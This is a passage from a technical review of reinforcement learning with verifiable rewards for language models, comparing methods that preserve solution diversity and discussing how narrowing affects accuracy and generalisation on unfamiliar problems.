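GRPO and MaxRL give the same results here because half the rollouts are correct. UCPO reduces A's lead, and at τ = 1 the two colourings would receive equal totals. Inverse-probability scaling puts B ahead. It gives the outcomes equal total rewards, but subtracting the group's mean from each rollout's reward then takes three times as much from A's total as from B's, because A has three rollouts and B has one.

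The equations for inverse-probability scaling show where this leads. In the softmax model, the score of outcome i changes at a rate of

$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

The factor p_i no longer multiplies the reward. The scores stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally rewarded solutions end up equally likely. In the earlier example, where path A started at 0.30, path B at 0.20 and a wrong answer at 0.50, A's score would rise at a rate of 0.4 and B's at 0.6, instead of 0.15 and 0.10 under the ordinary gradient.

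With graded rewards, the same property lowers the average reward. If one outcome earns 1 and 99 others earn 0.1 each, the best one ends up with only 9% of the probability. The method has no effect on a mathematics problem with a single right answer, because all the correct rollouts share one outcome. The method multiplies their rewards by the same number, and GRPO's standardization cancels that factor.

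### Results for the two rules

Sinha and colleagues tested their rule on HypoSpace, a benchmark where many hypotheses fit the evidence and a program can list them all. Its tasks are to find causal graphs that match the results of interventions, block structures that match a view from above, and logical rules that match observed traits. The figures show the share of valid solutions that the trained model's samples recovered. FlowRL is another method that aims for a spread of solutions.

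| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse-probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, averaged over five runs, but the method is sensitive to its settings. To keep very rare outcomes from getting very large weights, it treats any frequency below a floor as equal to the floor. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and floor on the causal graphs, and the 43.9% is the best result. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2% without a clear pattern. With a floor of 0.2, recovery was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64. A simple trade-off between bias and noise, which is how they describe this, would not make recovery rise, fall and rise again.

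Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on ordinary mathematics problems, where the number of possible solutions is unknown. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64, in per cent, over five benchmarks. It includes KL-Cov, the entropy control that restrains only the most influential tokens.

| Starting model | GRPO | KL-Cov | Pass@k training | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled, 1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 41.1 / 74.0 | 35.1 / 77.9 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
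| DeepSeek-distilled, 7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 48.8 / 81.7 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 31.6 / 70.3 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the best average pass@64 for all three models and matched GRPO's pass@1 on the two larger ones. The comparison leaves out the starting models, so it shows that UCPO loses less coverage than GRPO but not whether UCPO loses any. The largest single gain, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, amounts to four problems.

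Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct response that don't occur in the other correct responses to the same problem. The share was 0.182 with GRPO, 0.187 with Pass@k training and 0.215 with UCPO. The small gain from Pass@k training again suggests that reweighting problems does little to increase variety among the correct responses to each problem.

In practice, the formula favors longer responses, because q̂ is the probability of a whole text. If two correct responses each have an average token probability of 0.95 and one is 100 tokens longer, the longer one is about 170 times less likely. Without some adjustment for length, it would get nearly all of the extra weight, even if both used the same method. A uniform distribution over texts also isn't uniform over methods, since some methods can be worded in more ways than others.

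### Replaying one example of each solution

Inverse-probability scaling and UCPO can raise the weight of a rare solution only when it turns up among the current rollouts. D'Aliberti and colleagues remove that requirement by storing solutions. The first time a correct mode appears for a training problem, they save one example of it. The model then regularly trains on the saved examples, with the loss

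$$L = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c\in B}\frac{\log \pi(e_c)}{|e_c|}$$

where B is the set of modes found so far for the problem, e_c is the saved example of mode c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own discoveries, with equal weight for every mode however often the model finds it. In a simplified model, d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that a stored mode's probability can never shrink to zero. They combine replay with Dr. GRPO and with MaxRL, and call the versions Re:Dr and Re:Max.

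Averaged over the five domains, Re:Max raised a half-billion-parameter model's pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective modes (the number of equally common modes that would give the same diversity). Re:Max and Re:Dr also beat eight other RLVR methods on average, including UCPO. Some of those methods did well in one domain but poorly in the rest.

However, the comparison with the eight other methods favoured replay because it used only the half-billion-parameter model, whose training often broke down, leaving almost no groups with both correct and wrong rollouts. Reweighting current successes can't do much in such a run, while replaying old ones can rescue it. Replay also improved accuracy and diversity in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but it wasn't compared with the other eight methods at those sizes.

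To separate the effect of remembering solutions from that of balancing them, D'Aliberti and colleagues compared replaying each mode equally with replaying modes in proportion to how often the model had found them. Equal replay preserved more modes, about 0.6 more per graph-colouring problem, but accuracy averaged over the domains was about the same. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from remembering solutions rather than balancing them.

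Even with replay, variety remains modest. On the second level of graph colouring, replay raised the effective number of modes from 1.04 to 1.55 under Dr. GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 under MaxRL. Replay can only keep what sampling has found, and in the MathIR run with a 7-billion-parameter model, stored solutions rescued accuracy while diversity stayed close to zero. In the Python and PantryPlan tasks, where the starting model's answers were already varied, a KL penalty kept more diversity than replay did. Replay by mode also needs a program that recognizes modes, which isn't available for ordinary mathematics.

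### Assigning strategies in advance

Mesh Learning, from Huang and colleagues, gives the model alternative methods during training instead of relying on it to discover them. Before training, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes short descriptions of four different methods for each problem, without calculations or answers. Each description starts its own group of rollouts. At test time, the trained model has to propose a method itself, without these descriptions.

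A balancing term then stops any method from growing much faster than the rest. It measures how far the average log-probability of each method's correct responses has risen since before RLVR, turns the four values into shares with a softmax, and penalizes unequal shares. If the rises are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the shares are about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. The penalty pushes the fastest method down in proportion to its excess over 25% and pulls the slowest up. The penalty is zero if all four rise by the same amount, so it doesn't penalize general improvement. The term keeps the methods close to their original proportions rather than making them equally common.

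Across two Qwen models and four benchmarks, Mesh Learning beat the best ordinary baseline by 1.6 to 13.4 points on average accuracy. With Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME, its average accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best baseline. With 128 attempts, its lead was 32.6 points. It also led on programming problems and with a Phi model.

The size of the gains probably depends on the experimental setup. On the 2026 AIME, all the baselines eventually lost accuracy sharply, so Huang and colleagues compared their method with unstable runs. Qwen3-4B also started at only 62.5% on MATH-500, slightly below the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though it ran in its reasoning mode. This suggests that a token limit or a format rule may have kept many of its answers from being counted, and some of the improvement could then come from learning to stay within the limit or follow the format.

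### Does the trade-off disappear?

Most of these papers report better coverage with no or almost no loss in first-try accuracy. The table collects the main results for language models. Each figure is relative to GRPO in the same study unless noted otherwise.

| Method | First-try accuracy | Success over many attempts | Variety of correct solutions | Extra cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
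| Pass@k training (Lochab and colleagues' runs) | 4.7 to 6.7 points lower | pass@64 0.2 to 3.1 points higher | almost unchanged | little | 1.5B to 7B |
| MaxRL | similar or higher | above GRPO and the base model in 7 of 8 cases | falls in at least 4 of 5 ModeBench domains | none | 0.4B to 4B |
| Answer bonus or repetition penalty | usually higher | usually higher, up to pass@32 | not measured; more distinct answers on unsolved problems with the penalty | answer counts | 7B and 8B |
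| Inverse-probability scaling | not reported | 44% to 90% of valid solutions found, against 10% to 32% | same measure | little | not reported |
| UCPO | 2.0 points lower to 0.2 higher | pass@64 3.5 to 4.8 points higher | 0.215 against 0.182 | almost none | 1.5B to 7B |
| Mode replay | not separately reported | pass@8 up 90% on Dr. GRPO in the smallest model | 1.9 times as many effective modes | an extra update on up to 16 stored examples | 0.5B to 3B |
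| Mesh Learning | 1.6 to 13.4 points above the best baseline | pass@128 6.9 to 32.6 points above the baselines | not counted | four method descriptions per problem from another model | 4B and 7B |

On a single problem, a model can spread its responses over all the correct solutions and still be right every time, so diversity doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Methods that only rebalance correct solutions should therefore lose little accuracy, and UCPO's results on the two larger models are consistent with this.

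Different problems compete for a network's single set of weights and limited number of updates, so emphasizing hard problems leaves less for easy ones, which contribute most to pass@1 early in training. This disadvantage shows in MaxRL's slow start on the word problems and in an early checkpoint of Song and colleagues' Qwen model with the count-based bonus, which had a lower pass@1 than GRPO but a much higher pass@32. In both cases, the disadvantage disappeared with longer training. It apparently persists in pass@k training, because the objective stops rewarding improvement once a few attempts are enough to solve a problem.

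Whether there is "no loss" also depends on which method UCPO is compared with. In Lochab and colleagues' runs on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, UCPO slightly beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@64. But KL-Cov had the best pass@1, 1.2 points above UCPO, and UCPO had the best pass@64, 1.6 points above KL-Cov, so choosing between those two still involves a trade-off.

GRPO is a weak baseline for judging these methods, especially after many passes over the same data, because stopping a standard run early recovers much of the lost coverage, as does gating updates by the coverage left to gain. Song and colleagues included an early checkpoint, and their methods led in that comparison too on nearly every measure. Tajwar and colleagues' main comparison for the larger models used GRPO alone, and Sinha and colleagues compared their rule with GRPO and FlowRL. Huang and colleagues compared Mesh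 Learning with GRPO, its variants and two divergence penalties, but with none of the other methods in the table. The only comparison that included MaxRL, UCPO and replay used a half-billion-parameter model, so the ranking of these methods on larger reasoning models is unknown.

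## What narrowing means for generalisation

Most of the tests so far used problems much like those in training. A deployed model will also be given unfamiliar problems, problems in other subjects, and problems where a once-reliable method no longer works. Narrowing could hurt performance in all these cases, because a method the model has stopped using may be the one required for a new problem. Direct evidence of this is scarce, and much of the research on generalisation does not measure the diversity of solutions.

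### New kinds of problem

*OMEGA* generates mathematics problems from templates, so that researchers can control how test problems differ from training problems. A test problem may be a harder instance of a trained type, combine two skills that the model practised separately, or look familiar but need a different method. As an example of the last kind, a training problem might ask how many five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can solve by listing cases. The matching test problem gives n − 1 copies of each of three letters and asks for the number of words of length n. Listing cases is now impractical, but one can take all 3ⁿ strings of length n and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, since those would need n copies of it, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

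After GRPO training on 1,000 problems per setting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved most on harder instances of the problem types it had trained on. On logic puzzles, where it had started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points above it. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. Gains shrank as problems got harder. Training on the two easiest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems raised accuracy on the third level from 6% to 10% but left the fifth at 3%, and adding levels three and four to the training did not improve accuracy on the fifth. Accuracy on problems that combined two skills rose by about 6 points at best in most settings. On problems that needed a new method, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

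Narrowing can't explain most of these failures, because the base model had rarely solved the new-method problems before training. The exception is matrix rank, where the base model solved 70% of the test problems that called for an unfamiliar approach. Training raised accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 points but lowered accuracy on those test problems to 40%. *OMEGA* suggests that training entrenched a brittle method. That is plausible, but the study didn't count the methods the model used before and after training, and this was one setting out of seven.

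Accuracy fell similarly with difficulty on the bouncing-ball programs of Sun and colleagues. After training on basic problems, their model solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% at the next level, 15–50% at the level above that and fewer than 10% of the hardest. As reported earlier, it combined features well, but it failed when the motion needed a different kind of solution.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, looked at the methods themselves. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function on strings of digits, together with an output, and asked for two different inputs that produce it. As an invented example, suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5. For the output 312, the first digit of the input must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6 and the third 2 or 7. Pang and Wang call this kind of working backwards derivation. The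 alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole inputs and check them. A random guess here has a 1 in 625 chance of success for a four-digit output and about a 1 in 9.8 million chance for a ten-digit one.

On held-out functions with outputs of four to six digits, the trained model reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation in 85% of its responses. On three of the four harder test sets, it used derivation in less than half of its responses. Its accuracy dropped to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. In most failed responses, the model kept guessing until it hit the token limit.

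This is a different failure from narrowing. The model still had both methods, but this didn't help because it chose the worse one when conditions changed. Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal share of problems with exactly one valid input. These problems are less like the harder tests, which ask for several answers, but each step in deriving their answer is certain. Accuracy on the original kind of problem stayed about the same. On the harder sets, the model used derivation nearly twice as often and its accuracy rose substantially. The extra problems may also have made the model better at derivation, so the gain may not come only from choosing it more often.

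### Other domains and retained skills

When a model trains only on mathematics, RLVR usually preserves its other abilities better than SFT does, even though RLVR narrows the model's solutions more.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a Llama vision-language model on two tasks and tested it under changed rules. In one task, the model had to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the text version of this task, RL raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, and the test changed how it had to express its turns. RL raised per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

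Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a wider range of skills. They trained Qwen3-14B only on mathematics problems, once with RL that rewarded correct answers and once with SFT on a larger model's solutions. The RL version kept or improved its abilities in other areas, while the SFT version lost some of them, particularly on tasks that need little reasoning. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), every mathematics RL method tested on two Qwen models likewise maintained or slightly improved scores on BBH, a collection of general reasoning tasks, and on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

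Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. In their experiments, how much a model forgot depended on how far its responses to the new task had moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. The training method mattered mainly because it affected that distance. On-policy RL tends to keep the distance small because it reinforces responses the model already produces. For a small artificial task, they also built an SFT dataset that taught the task with the smallest possible shift. A network trained on this dataset forgot even less than one trained with RL.

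This explains how RLVR can narrow a model's solutions and still forget little. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 20% of the time. To always use the first method, it only has to become about three times as likely to give a kind of response that is already familiar. Imitating a teacher may require it to make likely a text that it would have produced once in a million attempts. That is a far larger change and probably disturbs more of the model's other behaviour, even if the teacher's examples contain more methods.

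Tests of forgetting also do not detect most of the losses that narrowing causes, because they mostly measure accuracy with one response per question. That accuracy hardly changes if the model loses a solution it used 1% of the time. In the SQL experiments of Li and colleagues, GRPO slightly raised single-answer accuracy on databases unlike those in training but sharply cut pass@16, a loss that the usual tests would not show.

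SFT sometimes generalises well. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. SFT on a DeepSeek model's puzzle solutions raised its pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from 9.4% to 27.0%, and RL on the puzzles then added only 2.6 points. The starting model wrote short solutions with almost no checking, so the DeepSeek solutions probably taught it a general way of working that also helped in mathematics.

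### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Generalisation can also fail because the method was never sound. A shortcut that gives the right answer on 90% of the training problems earns nearly as much reward as a valid argument, and training may converge on it if the model uses it more often. The shortcut then fails on problems where its hidden assumption is false. CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure, is meant to detect such cases, but it relies on a language model's judgement of the reasoning.

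Human grading provides a firmer test. For *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), experts marked models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model in the study earned less than 5%, although several did well in competitions that only check answers. Some responses put a final answer in a box when the problem had asked for a proof, which the researchers trace to training on answers a program can extract. The low scores can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone, because the developers had not published their full training methods and writing a proof is harder than finding an answer.

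Developers responded by rewarding the proofs themselves. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs as wrong, partly right or right, and to list the faults it found. DeepSeek also checked whether those faults were real, because the grader could otherwise give the right grade but invent its reasons. It then trained a second model to write proofs, rewarding it for the grade each proof received and for assessing its own work accurately. With a lot of computation per problem, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

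A formal proof checker such as Lean can reject unsound reasoning without a learned grader, but it does not prevent narrowing. Two valid proofs still earn the same reward, just as two correct answers do, so the objective favours neither. He, Fried and Welleck found that GRPO reinforced unlikely solutions less often than likely ones in formal theorem proving, where every rewarded solution was a valid proof.

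### When a correct solution stops working

Lochab and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep several solutions. Suppose a problem has m correct solutions and a change in conditions disables up to s of them. They prove that a model that spreads its responses evenly over all m retains the most probability of success in the worst case, namely

$$1 - \frac{s}{m}$$

This holds because the worst change disables the s solutions that the model uses most. These account for at least s/m of its responses, and for exactly s/m only if the model uses all m solutions equally often.

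The table below gives the figures for four solutions. The last column assumes that each solution is equally likely to be the one that fails, that attempts are independent, and that someone can recognize a correct response.

| Share of responses using each solution | Success per attempt if the most-used solution fails | Average success per attempt if a random solution fails | Average chance of a success in four attempts if a random solution fails |
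|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 75% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 30% | 75% | 94% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |

The theorem concerns only the worst case. If one of four solutions, chosen at random, stops working, the average success rate on a single attempt is 75% however the model divides its probability among them, because a model that relies on one solution always fails a quarter of the time and is unaffected otherwise. Variety improves the average only when the model gets repeated attempts. Given four attempts, a model that knows only the broken solution fails every time, while a model that uses all four will probably try one that works.

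An even spread across methods can also be a mistake. Suppose one method fails in 1% of new situations and the other three fail in 20%. A model that always uses the reliable method succeeds on its first attempt 99% of the time, compared with about 85% for an even spread. Narrowing is an improvement here, unless the user can make several attempts. It is also harmless when any valid answer will do and conditions stay the same. In the tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly while nearly always repeating itself, so a user who needed only one colouring lost nothing.

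### Experiments that vary diversity

Lochab and colleagues didn't test their theorem by changing conditions after training. Two other studies changed the amount of diversity, one before RL and one during it, and then measured results on less familiar problems.

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected two equally large sets of correct solutions from one pool, one with widely differing sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. They fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on each set and then gave both versions the same RL. On 321 kinds of puzzle left out of fine-tuning, the version trained on diverse solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. RL had included these puzzles, so they weren't entirely new, but the diverse version also led on puzzles harder than any in either stage. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that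 the other version missed, while the other solved 53 that it missed.

Results in mathematics are similar. When one model wrote all the candidate solutions, selecting diverse ones raised average pass@8 across ten benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points. In another experiment, students taught by five teachers did better on *OMEGA*'s combined-skill problems than those taught by one, even when neither training stage used *OMEGA*. But using more teachers changes more than variety, so the first result better isolates the effect of variety.

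Zhang and colleagues varied only the examples, so their experiments support a causal claim about variety in the examples, but they don't establish that narrowing during RL does harm. The size of the puzzle result is also uncertain, because it comes from single runs and a comparison with a deliberately repetitive set, which may have over-represented a few kinds of puzzle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that diverse examples help because more problems then yield both right and wrong rollouts, which GRPO needs. Before RL, 35 of 64 mathematics problems yielded both with the diverse examples and 30 did with the similar ones, so the support for that explanation is slight.

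Maniparambil and colleagues varied diversity during RL itself. Starting from the model that had imitated puzzle solutions, they ran two versions of RL on the same puzzles. The plain version rewarded correct solutions and gave some credit for partly correct ones. The other added a novelty bonus, which depends on how surprising a correct response is to a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The bonus looks only at the 100 most surprising tokens, compares them with those in the other correct responses to the same puzzle, and adds or subtracts at most 0.2 from the reward. The table shows the results on 100 very hard olympiad problems, in per cent:

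| Training, all on puzzles | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.5 | 16 |
| SFT | 2.7 | 23 |
| SFT, then plain RL | 2.8 | 29 |
| SFT, then RL with novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36 |

Plain RL widened coverage in a subject the model had never trained on, which is further evidence that narrowing on the training problems need not mean lower coverage elsewhere. But it also made some habits rarer. On the olympiad problems, the model put forward a tentative idea 0.6 times per response, down from 2.0 after SFT, and went back on a failed approach 0.08 times, down from 0.41. With the novelty bonus, it backtracked as often as it had after SFT and put forward tentative ideas about 60% as often. However, the bonus lowered average accuracy on the four puzzle types to about 57%, compared with 64% for plain RL.

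The novelty version fit the training puzzles less well and did better in a new subject, as one would expect if narrowing hurts generalisation, but the evidence isn't strong. Of the 100 problems, both versions solved the same 20, the novelty version alone solved another 16 and, by subtraction, the plain version alone solved 9. If a coin flip decided each of the 25 problems that only one version solved, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The novelty figures also come from the checkpoint at which that run did best on mathematics, which may inflate them. On an easier set of olympiad problems, plain RL scored slightly higher at pass@32, 73% against 71%.

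The proposed mechanism rests on a correlation. On the 16 problems that only the novelty version solved, the sequences of steps that signal recovery from a failed approach appeared in 3 of its 24 correct responses and 8 of its 488 wrong ones. They were far more common in correct responses, but 21 of the 24 contained none, so recovery can't directly explain most of the gain. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic, not as proof of cause for each problem.

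### When training success selects the wrong behaviour

Narrowing is clearly harmful when the behaviour that succeeds in training fails elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues designed their Alice and Bob experiment to show this. The same multiple-choice questions appeared under two labels, A and B. Alice answered the questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Before RL, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly under each label.

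RL on the A questions, which selected Alice, raised accuracy there to 63% and cut accuracy on the B questions to zero. Training on the B questions had the opposite result. Training had changed which behaviour the model used without removing its knowledge, since the questions were identical apart from the label and the original model had answered 65% of them correctly. The training score alone would have shown steady improvement.

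A larger version had six labels and 20 behaviours. Each behaviour answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. RL on three labels selected the one behaviour that answered all three. Accuracy on those labels rose to roughly 60%, while accuracy on the other three fell to zero.

Keeping both Alice and Bob would have preserved some success on each version, but variety helps only if one of the surviving behaviours works in the new conditions. In another experiment, each question included a year, and the model mixed three behaviours, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. RL on questions from 2025 raised the behaviour with the 2025 cutoff to 81% of responses, and RL on questions from 2026 then raised the one with the 2026 cutoff to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout, and no mixture of the three behaviours could have improved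 it, because they all refused those questions.

Barzdukas and colleagues used SFT to install these neatly separated behaviours, mostly in a one-billion-parameter model, and marked the change in conditions with an explicit label. They don't claim that behaviours are so neatly separated in ordinary models. The same pattern appeared with a 27-billion-parameter model and with two different reading and science tests in place of the labels. The experiments show that this kind of failure is possible, but they don't measure how common it is.

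Their theory also suggests how narrowing between equally good solutions, which looks harmless, could cause a failure later. Suppose a hypothetical third behaviour, Carol, answers both versions correctly. Carol and Alice earn the same reward on the A questions, so training on those questions favours whichever was more common at the start. If that is Alice, the model loses the behaviour that would have generalised, and the training score doesn't show the loss. If a tenth of the training questions came from version B, Alice would fail on them and Carol would earn more reward on average. Training would then favour Carol even if it started out rarer, provided the model still sampled it often enough to learn from its successes.
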